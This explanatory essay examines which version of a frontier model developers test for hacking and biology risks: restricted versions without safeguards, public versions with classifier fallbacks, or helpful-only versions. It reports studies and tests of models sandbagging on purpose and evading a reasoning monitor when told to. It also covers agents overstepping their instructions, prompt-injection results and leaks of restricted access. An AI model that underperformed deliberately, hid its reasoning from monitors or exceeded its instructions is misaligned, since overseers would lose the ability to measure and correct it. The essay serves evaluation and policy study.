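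The team tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The gap grew with model size because larger models contain more knowledge that refusals can keep out of their answers.

Multiplying the two numbers gives only a rough estimate. The proxy questions are harmless, and a model that answers these multiple-choice questions correctly may be unable to guide someone through a real attack. The model might also comply mostly with requests it handles badly. The authors say a better measure would use realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they know of no such test and think publishing one could be a serious security risk.

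### Abilities that a model hides

A refusal is easy to spot, but a model might also get questions wrong on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. It could do so to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring, or because a developer had trained it to fool auditors. The tester would see what looks like an ordinary mistake, with no refusal to correct for.

To find out which elicitation methods can recover withheld abilities, researchers train models to hide abilities that they are known to have. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

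For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one kind of problem often recovered the ability to solve other kinds too.

When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model improved but often stayed well below its true level. This makes the most capable models hard to test, since good examples of what they can do may not exist. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, only a way to tell good answers from bad ones. It often worked, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer, because there was too little to reward.

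*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two underperformed on purpose. The other three did not, but had odd behaviors meant to attract suspicion. A blue team had to identify the two underperforming models.

The blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. Prompting was especially misleading. The team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and one of the sandbaggers improved less than some honest models did. One model the team found suspicious was a small, weak one that the red team had padded to look bigger.

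In a second phase, the blue team could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test task fully restored the hidden ability and exposed a sandbagger that the team had missed. It also improved some of the honest models, one by ten percentage points, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. This isn't much of a problem for measuring ability, because a tester who wants to know a model's maximum ability can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

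The blue team also tried training the models to stop refusing, which is how developers make a helpful-only version. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on the other tests generally got worse. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), had recovered hidden abilities with this kind of training, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the tests. A helpful-only version may therefore rarely refuse and still sandbag as much as before.

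Training a model on the wrong task can also fail to reveal a withheld ability. One of the two sandbagging models underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking. A tester may therefore need an example of the dangerous task done correctly.

The evidence for training is mixed. Niyigaba and colleagues used two kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*. One is password-locked, and the other is "circuit-broken", meaning that its internal processing breaks down on the locked questions. On a password-locked Mistral model, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 18% accuracy, while the team's own method reached 52%. That method retrains only the parts of the network whose connections change most when a model underperforms.

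But five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, reached 51% on the same model. On a second password-locked Mistral, worked examples beat the new method 58% to 52%. For these models, the new method clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but much less clearly on a good prompt. Fine-tuning may have done badly because the study used only a few multiple-choice examples, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Testers should probably try both prompting and training, since neither was reliably better.

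Researchers trained all these models to hide their abilities, usually with a simple trigger. A model that decided for itself when to underperform might resist training better, but it might also be easier to catch if it had to reason about the decision in writing.

As a test, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP questions, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then checked the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When the instructions also told Astra to evade detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had got wrong on purpose. The monitor had caught nearly all such questions with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

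The experiment shows what Astra can do when told to, but gives no evidence that it does this unprompted. When the instructions mentioned the monitor but didn't ask the model to evade it, Astra didn't try to hide what it was doing. Still, transcript reviews like Anthropic's for Mythos 5 become less reassuring as models get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

### What a low score can prove

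OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because other prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more ability. A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. Breaking into a test system shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the tester hasn't found the right approach.

High scores can mislead too, if the model had help that it wouldn't have in real use. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick the working proteins out of five candidates without knowing how many worked. Some early versions of Astra inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one did. OpenAI has since retired the test.

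How much effort testers should put into elicitation depends on what the people they are worried about could do. A vetted customer of a closed model can spend months improving prompts and building tools, but can't ordinarily retrain the model. For that customer, a helpful-only version with good tools is a reasonable stand-in for the worst case. Someone who stole the weights could also retrain the model, so a test for that danger has to include the kind of training OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

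## Which version do published safety reports test, and how far apart are the results?

For their June system card, Anthropic's testers used different versions for different subjects. They measured hacking ability on Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and published no hacking scores for Fable 5. They put harmful requests to both versions. For biology, they used the final Mythos 5 in some tests and an earlier helpful-only version in others.

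Anthropic says it used Mythos 5 in the hacking tests because that version's score shows what the underlying model can do, which matters most for judging risk, and because it is the version the vetted cyberdefenders get.

Anthropic's use of the word "safeguards" changed between its April and June cards. In April, it described the final Mythos Preview as including safeguards, in contrast to the helpful-only version. In June, it described Mythos 5 as lacking them, in contrast to Fable 5. Anthropic released both Mythos models to vetted partners and had trained both to refuse harmful requests. The labels differ mainly because the point of comparison changed, so they don't show that Anthropic had started testing a less protected kind of model.

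### The gap in hacking scores

Fable 5 has no published hacking scores, so the nearest substitute is its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 on the four tests in the June card.

| Test | Result counted | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 147 | Trials ending in a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
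| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model gained some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets the model made crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The Firefox test starts from 50 kinds of crash that an earlier Claude model found in version 147 of the browser. The model has to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which JavaScript code in a browser should never be able to do. It gets five attempts at each kind, 250 in all. The test runs only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally contains a compromised page, so the 88.4% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 could take over a Firefox user's computer.

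ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley (2026), tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. An automatic checker gives credit for partial progress by awarding up to 16 "flags", from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. It rearranges the memory between checks so the model can't pass by writing down an address it saw.

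In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, the model has to find a flaw in fully patched open-source software without any hint about where it is, and then start building an exploit. The test has about 830 targets from 228 projects. CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, is easier in one respect because the model gets a description of a known flaw and only has to trigger it.

The gap is small when the model has to trigger a flaw and very large when it has to turn the flaw into an attack. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained control of a processor register, which earns half credit, but it rarely went on to run its own code. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 earned at least half credit in 90.0% of the Firefox trials and Opus 5, a newer Opus model, did so in 87.2%, a gap of about 3 points. In the same trials, Mythos 5 produced complete exploits 88.4% of the time and Opus 5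 did so 52.4% of the time, a gap of 36 points.

CyberGym's gap is also small because both models score near the top of the scale, which is why Anthropic dropped the test from the September card. A report that relied on CyberGym alone would make the choice of version look unimportant.

### How Anthropic inferred Fable's scores

Anthropic checked how Fable 5's classifiers respond to ExploitBench, and they flagged 407 of 410 episodes. The episodes covered five attempts at each of 41 flaws, and Anthropic ran the full set twice, once with a message urging the model to continue if it stopped early. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.8 would take over nearly every time, so Fable 5 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8 and give attackers nothing extra.

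This estimate is reasonable but could be too high or too low. Anthropic obtained its ExploitBench scores with all safeguards off, so a Fable user whose request goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own cyber safeguards, may get less help than the 40% suggests. But the classifiers took an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300, to flag an episode, and Opus 4.8 might benefit from what the stronger model had worked out by then. Testing Fable 5 with the fallback on would have shown which effect was larger.

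The result also depends on the customer's settings. Fable 5's hacking score could be roughly the same as Opus 4.8's with a fallback, or roughly zero without one, because flagged attempts would then end.

In September, Anthropic made the same inference for Fable 5.1, although the model's safeguards now let it search source code for flaws, the first step in OSS-Fuzz. Mythos 5.1 crashed 78.7% of the targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in June. If Fable 5.1 does the searching itself before a classifier intervenes, its crash rate could be much closer to Mythos 5.1's. Anthropic says the classifiers fired consistently across all its cyber tests, but the OSS-Fuzz result also depends on how early they fired.

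The gap between the versions in building exploits has grown. Mythos 5.1 produced a working Firefox exploit in 245 of 250 trials (98%) and a complete exploit in 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cyber requests even though it had released Opus 5. As long as Opus 4.8 remains the fallback, each improvement in the underlying model widens the gap. If Anthropic switched the fallback to Opus 5, the public version could become better at hacking with no change to Fable's weights, although Opus 5's own safeguards would limit the effect.

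### Which model took the biology tests

The June card leaves some doubt about which version produced one important biology result. In a planning exercise, three teams with plant-disease specialists and three with general microbiologists used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic called this the strongest single sign that the model might be approaching CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare experts. Anthropic says in the overview of methods that this exercise used the final Mythos 5, but says in the results that participants in its human-run evaluations "generally" used the earlier helpful-only version. The difference may matter little here, since neither version is likely to refuse to help defend a crop, but it would matter more for a harmful task.

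The September card contradicts itself more plainly. At the start of the risk findings, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations in that part of the card on the final Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it says several scores come from an earlier helpful-only version because the final model tended to refuse. The second statement is more specific and probably correct. But the discussion of the automated CB-1 results refers only to "Mythos 5.1", so readers can't tell from it which model produced which scores.

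The experts who worked with the helpful-only version complained of overoptimistic plans, doses that turned out to be guesses, and errors of scale. Anthropic saw some of these problems in the final Mythos 5.1 too, but said they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the released model could be a better assistant than the one the experts rated. Testers use a helpful-only version to avoid underestimating a model, but using one here may have led to an underestimate.

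In a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. The main label would not show this. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people instead of real ones.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from another planning exercise, which used Mythos 5.2. Of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. No team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have changed the decision, which a report can leave unclear even when it names the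 version tested.

### Where Anthropic tested both versions

Anthropic's June card gives results for both versions on openly harmful requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5 avoided helping with the harm in 96.94% of its replies and Mythos 5 in 97.09%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. On innocent requests about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% and Mythos 5 refused 0.03%.

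The two versions probably score alike because their classifiers differ on hacking and biology, which most of the 16 areas don't involve. In those other areas, both versions rely on the same refusal training. Adding the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model in its Claude app raised Fable 5's score to 98.51%, an increase about ten times the difference between the two versions. The choice between Fable and Mythos therefore hardly matters for this kind of test, but a report needs to specify whether the model had those instructions.

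The September results include a gap on ordinary technical work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proof. Anthropic attributed the difference to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards had intervened. In paddo's view, this is the drawback of safeguards that fire on work unrelated to hacking.

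The five-point gap is approximate because each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of it. The size of the gap also depends on how testers handle tasks that trigger a safeguard. On two other tests that paddo cites, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every such task. A customer who got an answer from the fallback model might have done better.

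Mythos doesn't always have the worse safety results. paddo reports that in September Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, with its normal safeguards on, against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to take control of an AI agent. In one set of attacks, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. Attacks succeeded only when the fallback model replied, and none succeeded in the 2,826 replies from Fable 5.1.

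The comparison between the two models is unfair because the classifiers had passed the most suspicious requests to the fallback. Even so, a tester who examined only Mythos 5.1 would have missed the attacks that worked on the public version.

Anthropic found a similar effect when it tested the model's general conduct. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that Fable's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends) would be similar to Mythos 5's because they were the same underlying model. In September it tested Fable 5.1 with the fallbacks on. According to the passage paddo quotes, Fable 5.1 came out slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Knowing that the two versions shared the same weights would not have revealed this difference.

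Using Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's Claude Security product, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches, fits neither label. All Claude Enterprise customers can use the product, but they can't send prompts to the model directly. A score for Mythos 5.1 shows what the model inside the product can do, but is weak evidence of how much of that ability a customer could misuse.

### The November comparison table

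The scores for Anthropic's models on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* come from tests with safeguards on, unless a note says otherwise. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the other version, Mythos 5.2, scored 75.3%.

The notes are easy to miss. In the column headed "Fable 5.2", the protein-design score and the two cybersecurity scores, including 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, are from Mythos 5.2. Someone choosing a product might reasonably think these scores describe Fable 5.2, but its users are likely to get an answer from Opus 4.8 for much of the same work.

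The comparison with OpenAI has the same problem, because the 61% on CyScenarioBench in the "GPT-6 Astra" column belongs to the restricted GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, the companies' scores on this test also come from different tasks. The 15-point lead of Mythos 5.2 is therefore between two restricted models tested on different tasks, although the columns are named after public models. The table has no cyber score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

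### OpenAI makes nearly the opposite choice

OpenAI's system card for Astra also uses results from several versions. OpenAI's choice of which version to test for exploit development is close to Anthropic's, but the two companies make nearly opposite choices for biology.

| Ability tested | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building exploits | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Astra with Daybreak Blue access |
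| Biology, lower threshold | Earlier helpful-only version | Released Astra, refusals counted as successes |
| Biology, higher threshold | Mostly the final Mythos 5 in automated tests | Helpful-only version, with some results from the released Astra |

Each company's choice of which version to test partly reflects what its models tend to refuse. Readers can't assume that different companies' results measure the same thing.

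Both companies report a score on what seems to be the same test of virology troubleshooting. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. Astra scores lower than that if its refusals count as wrong and higher if they count as right. The test software can also change how models rank. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%.

### The case for publishing both results

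In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that companies should test each model before and after adding safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. They made this general argument before Anthropic split its models into Fable and Mythos.

Reporting results both with and without safeguards shows whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether the public can use it. If a company reports only that its public model fails to write exploits, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards block it. A thief who stole the weights would gain little if the model lacked the ability. But if the safeguards were blocking it, the thief would gain a capable hacking tool, and the government might want much tighter security at the company. If the company reports only that the model succeeds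 without safeguards, readers can't tell whether a member of the public could get the same help.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed the leading companies' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely tested both versions. Methods also varied, and many results were too vague to guide policy. They recommended requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies and to meet a minimum standard for what they publish.

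If both versions' scores are published, a large gap between them could show attackers how much they would gain by getting past the safeguards. That risk seems modest for headline scores, since they don't explain how to get past the safeguards and Anthropic already publishes Mythos's hacking results. Detailed transcripts would be riskier, but they could be shared only with governments.

A more practical problem with "before" and "after" scores is that a model can have more than one set of safeguards. Mythos 5.2 has three tiers of cyber access and another programme for biology. Two scores would show the ends of the range, but an organisation with Red Team Access would have to guess where its own version lies between them.

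The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology, reviewed some of the same disclosures for its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Of the seven companies it graded, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. The other four included xAI and Meta. The institute ranked OpenAI second overall, behind Anthropic, and credited it with assessing risks on models without their safeguards. The index predates the Fable, Mythos and GPT-6 models, so it can't show how these companies compare now. It suggests that the choice of version was a secondary problem for much of the industry in 2025, because several companies had few such results to publish for any version.

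### What a report would have to state

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It comes with a three-page template. Under the standard, developers should report, among other things, which version they tested, how that version relates to the one they released, and which safeguards were active.

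On those points, Anthropic's June card does well for hacking because it names the model, says the safeguards were off and explains why. The biology results are weaker, since Anthropic only assumed the helpful-only version was similar to the released one. The September card falls short in biology because it makes two conflicting statements about the version tested.

STREAM's questions about the version need some additions for models that send requests to one another and come in several access tiers. At a minimum, a report would have to give the following for each result:

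- **The weights.** The developer should say whether it tested the released model, an earlier one, a helpful-only version or a specially trained one. If it didn't test the released model, it should give at least one direct comparison between the two.
- **The safeguards and the date.** "Safeguards off" is too vague when refusal training remains. The report should name the classifiers that were on, the access tier and any standing instructions.
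- **What happened when a safeguard intervened.** The attempt may have ended, scored zero or passed to another model. The report should name that model and say how often this happened.
- **How the testers scored refusals.** The report should give the rule and the number of refusals, so that readers can apply a different one.
- **Who can use that version.** If no customer can, the report should say which released version comes closest.
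- **Whether the developer measured or inferred the result.** An inferred score should come with the reasoning behind it.

In June 2026, Anthropic tested the final Mythos 5 with its cyber classifiers off and its refusal training in place, a version that vetted cyberdefenders could use. The model produced a working Firefox exploit in 221 of 250 trials. Anthropic published no Firefox score for Fable 5, but inferred that it would perform about as well as Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 22 trials.

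## If the least restricted version passes, are the others safe?

By late 2026, customers could get the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 in at least five versions: the public Fable 5.2, three cyber tiers and a life-science programme. Testing each one for every kind of severe harm would take a lot of expert time, so a developer might prefer to test only the version with the fewest safeguards. If that version can't help much with an attack, the more protected ones presumably can't either.

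The argument is easier to check in symbols. Let U(version, threat) be the most help that a user of a version can get towards a particular threat, such as making a known biological weapon. Let T be the capability threshold for that threat. Each version also has a set of relevant safeguards left on. The argument has three premises:

1. Removing a safeguard never lowers what a user can get. If every safeguard left on in version A is also on in version B, then U(A, threat) ≥ U(B, threat).
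2. The tested version has every relevant safeguard removed, so its set is empty.
3. The tested version stays below the threshold, so U(tested version, threat) < T.

The empty set is a subset of every set, so no version can give more help than the tested one:

U(any version, threat) ≤ U(tested version, threat) < T

Premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs. Mythos 5 still has its refusal training, so its set of safeguards is never empty. But Fable 5 has the same training, and the conclusion follows as long as the tested version has no safeguard that another version lacks. Mythos 5's pass then depends partly on its refusals. If someone later found a jailbreak that got past them, U could rise for both versions, and the developer would have to test again.

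Premise 3 is hard to establish for any version because a test gives only a lower bound on U. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to help judge whether the model could automate AI research. In a statement that Anthropic published, METR said it could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought full automation was unlikely, partly because of other information from Anthropic.

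If the tested version is above the threshold, nothing follows about the others, and the developer has to show that each version's safeguards work.

### Can removing a safeguard make a model less helpful?

Removing classifiers usually makes a model more helpful, often by a lot. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with default safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On tasks that simulate an attack to test a system's defences, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

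Fable's classifiers are a more complicated case, because they pass flagged requests to another model. That model may answer a request the newer one would have refused, as happened in Anthropic's September tests of Fable 5.1. A user can then get an answer because a safeguard is on, which contradicts premise 1.

Anthropic had run a smaller check in June, in which a helpful-only Claude model tried to draw other models into misuse. It ran about 440 investigations of each model. Fable 5, with its safeguards and fallback on, was less susceptible overall than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. More than half of the Fable 5 conversations fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not include Mythos 5, so the results can't show how often the fallback gave a user help that Mythos 5 would have refused.

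A tester can fix this problem fairly simply by checking that the fallback model is below the threshold too, since the user also has access to it. The two models could still achieve more together than either does alone, for example if the weaker one continues from the stronger one's unfinished work.

Refusal training is harder to remove because the developer has to change the weights, and the new model may differ in other ways. OpenAI compared the released Astra with a helpful-only version on three new biology tests for its Critical threshold:

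| Test | Released Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of small changes on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only model did better on the two virus tests and worse on the protein test. On an older protein-binding test, which OpenAI is retiring, both models scored zero.

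Some of these differences could be due to chance. The coronavirus test pairs three bat viruses with 35 mammals' versions of the protein that the viruses attach to. There are at most 105 pairings, and OpenAI scores the model only on those whose results it has held back. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.43, between the two Astra results. Running each version several times and publishing the spread of scores would help readers judge whether the helpful-only version is really better.

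The extra training may also have reduced the helpful-only model's skill. This generally happened to the models in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging study, though not to gpt-oss. The protein in Astra's test is a well-studied human one, so the released model was unlikely to withhold help. Removing refusals would therefore do little to raise a helpful-only version's score on that test, while any loss of skill could lower it. A request about how coronaviruses enter cells is more likely to trigger a refusal. This explanation fits the results, but three tests are too few to confirm it.

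OpenAI deals with the problem by reporting whichever score is closer to the threshold. This errs slightly on the side of caution. If two models are equally capable and their scores have independent random errors from the same normal distribution, the higher score will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations too high.

Even the higher of the two scores can be too low, because both versions may score below what the model could achieve. Suppose Astra would score 0.50 with no refusals and no loss of skill. If refusals lower the released version's score by 0.08 and extra training lowers the helpful-only version's by 0.05, they score 0.42 and 0.45, so the higher score is still 0.05 too low. An error of that size would not change any result in the table. It would matter more on a fourth test, in which the model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble, because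 Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

### Versions that can't be ranked

Premise 2 requires one version to have fewer safeguards than all the others. Anthropic's cyber tiers and life-science programme each relax safeguards that the other keeps, so neither version is the less restricted one. OpenAI also runs its cyber and biology programmes separately.

A tester can avoid this problem by ranking the versions separately for each threat. For hacking, the biology safeguards are mostly irrelevant, and the least restricted version of Mythos 5.2 is presumably the one with Specialized Access. For biological weapons, it is the life-science version, so two tests could replace five.

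Testing each version separately works less well for a plan that needs help with both hacking and biology. A group with access to both programmes could do the hacking in one version and the biology in the other, and neither test would show what the group could achieve with both. To cover such a group, a tester would need a version with both sets of safeguards off, even if no customer can get one.

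Versions are easier to rank within one subject, because each of Anthropic's cyber tiers is meant to allow more than the one below. But "reduced" safeguards can still block most of what a tester wants to measure. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in OpenAI's Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate test, which covers a much broader range of cyber requests. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the remaining safeguards are working. The 3.5% therefore doesn't show that Astra lacks the ability, or that customers with Daybreak Red would get equally little help.

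### Different weights, tools and budgets

Premise 1 compares versions that differ only in their safeguards. Some less restricted versions also have different weights, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber did. GPT-5.5 with its classifiers off might refuse work that GPT-5.5-Cyber would do, and GPT-5.5-Cyber might be worse at some tasks that both attempt. Either one could score low on a test where the other scores high, so both need testing.

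Updates cause the same problem. Anthropic described the model behind its September versions as its most capable yet, so a low score for Mythos 5 in June would have given no assurance about Mythos 5.1.

Developers sometimes use one model's test results to judge another. For Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic ruled out dangerous levels of AI research ability partly because a more capable earlier model had stayed below the threshold. Mythos 5 was more capable than any of Anthropic's earlier models, so Anthropic had to assess it directly. OpenAI did not run its Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the lower High threshold.

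Skipping tests is reasonable for a model that is clearly weaker, but a model can be weaker on one set of tests and stronger on another. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than Astra's refusal-adjusted results on all four High tests. On the Critical tests, it scored slightly higher than Astra on two of the four: 0.534 against 0.528 for the gene-therapy virus, and 0.463 against 0.45 for cell entry. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and both models stayed below every Critical threshold. If the scores had been near a threshold, OpenAI could not have safely relied on Astra's results to skip testing GPT-6 Sol.

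Which of two models scores higher can also depend on how much computing they use. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing challenges, GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both wrote about the same amount of text. But GPT-5.6 Sol could make use of a much larger computing budget, and its best result was 30.3%, compared with 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol. A tester with a small budget would have wrongly picked GPT-6 Sol as the more dangerous model.

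The same applies to time limits. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a widely used browser, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. Astra's first working attack took 29 hours, but the experts later found that the copy it had broken into lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure, even with the same model and safeguards.

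A test therefore supports a claim about every version only if the tested version has tools and a budget at least as good as any customer's. This is hard to guarantee when a customer can build new tools and spend months on one target.

### One test or several

Mythos 5.2 has four possible levels of cyber safeguards, counting the standard one, and two of biology safeguards, which makes eight combinations. Anthropic offers five of them. A single test with every safeguard off would cover all eight, because they share the same weights. It would also stay valid if Anthropic loosened a classifier, as it did several times in 2026. A developer that tested each version separately would have to repeat the affected tests after every such change.

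Unlike a single test of the least restricted version, separate tests show how much help each group of customers gets, and they can reveal surprises such as the fallback problem. Low scores on separate tests are harder to interpret, because a safeguard may have caused them.

For a claim that no version reaches a threshold, I would rather see one thorough test than five quick ones, if forced to choose.

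A thorough test would cover both the final weights with the classifiers off and a helpful-only version trained from those weights. The developer would test each with generous tools and time, and use the higher score.

### When the model itself causes the harm

U(version, threat) measures the help a user can get, so the argument doesn't apply to harm that no user asked for, such as a model sabotaging the work it was given. The danger of that kind of harm depends on how the model tends to behave, where people use it, how many use it and who monitors it. A public version can be worse in several of these respects.

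In its June card, Anthropic added two such risks because anyone could use Fable 5. The model could undermine research at other companies that build advanced AI, or decisions inside major governments, for instance by shaping the information that reaches officials. Anthropic's earlier risk assessment for Mythos Preview included neither risk because that model was never on general release.

Anthropic thought neither risk was significant, mainly because it found no sign in testing that the model had consistent goals of its own that would lead it to do such things. It also expected other developers and governments to make limited use of the model. It rated monitoring a weak protection in both cases, because Anthropic can see much less of what happens at a customer than inside its own company.

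Testing Mythos 5 alone would not be enough to assess these risks, even if the two versions had the same users, because Fable 5's behaviour is a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. Anthropic acknowledges this, and relied on its earlier assessment of Opus 4.8 for that part of the mixture.

Wide release also matters because rare behaviour is hard to find in a test:

expected incidents = chance per conversation × number of conversations

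Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations would have about a 3% chance of catching it. A restricted release with 10,000 conversations would probably have no cases, while a public release with 10 million would have about 100.

A model could in principle exploit this by misbehaving so rarely that testers miss it. Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5 could do so by asking it to take a harmless action 1% of the time, with 4,000 attempts in each set-up. The model sometimes took the action when the prompt supplied a random code or told it to make up a random string and use that to decide. It never did when it had to work out its own method. This is reassuring about deliberately rare misbehaviour, but a model can also misbehave rarely without planning to, because the situation that triggers the misbehaviour is rare.

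The restricted versions have risks of their own. Someone with Specialized Access may run the model on systems that control a power grid, where one mistake could do more damage than thousands of mistakes in office work. For this kind of harm, testing one version can't replace testing the other.

A helpful-only version may be a fair guide to some of what the ordinary model does without being asked. Anthropic ran about 1,450 investigations on the helpful-only Mythos 5 and found that it took harmful actions on its own initiative about as rarely as the ordinary model. One of the larger differences was that it more often recognised that a request was wrong and helped anyway. The check was lightweight and gave the model no real computer to work on, so it is weaker evidence about long tasks with powerful tools.

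Results can also change when the same model goes into a new product. In late September, OpenAI used Astra to power "dots", agents that run continuously and have their own cloud computers. Giving Astra more simulated time had little effect on how often it tried to get around a warning. But when OpenAI gave a dot a series of related tasks, the share of runs in which it moderately overstepped its instructions rose from 8.6% with five tasks in between to 19.7% with ten. The breaches were fairly minor, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and OpenAI saw no severe ones.

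Protection against the model's own misbehaviour can vary within the public version too. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause a conversation if it finds something serious. Developers who use Astra through an older interface, Chat Completions, don't get this monitoring, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On the newer Responses interface, the monitor checks every request that uses tools, but in some set-ups it can't link the requests together or pause the work automatically.

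## How could a restricted version reach people it was not meant for?

A restricted version can help the wrong people in four ways. A vetted user can misuse it, or someone else can gain a vetted user's access. Someone can steal the weights and run them without the developer's safeguards. A member of the public can defeat the safeguards on the public version, which amounts to getting the restricted one if the two share their weights.

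### Misuse and mistakes by vetted users

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*), but each could give it to many of its staff. In April, when about 40 companies had access, David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at those companies could probably use the model, and said that a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

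The arithmetic supports Lindner even if nearly everyone is honest. Suppose each user independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing or leaking the access in a given year:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(number of users)

With 5,000 users the chance is about 39%, and with 500 it is about 5%. I made up the 1 in 10,000 figure, but any small number gives the same pattern. That is a good reason for Anthropic to cap the number of users in its upper cyber tiers.

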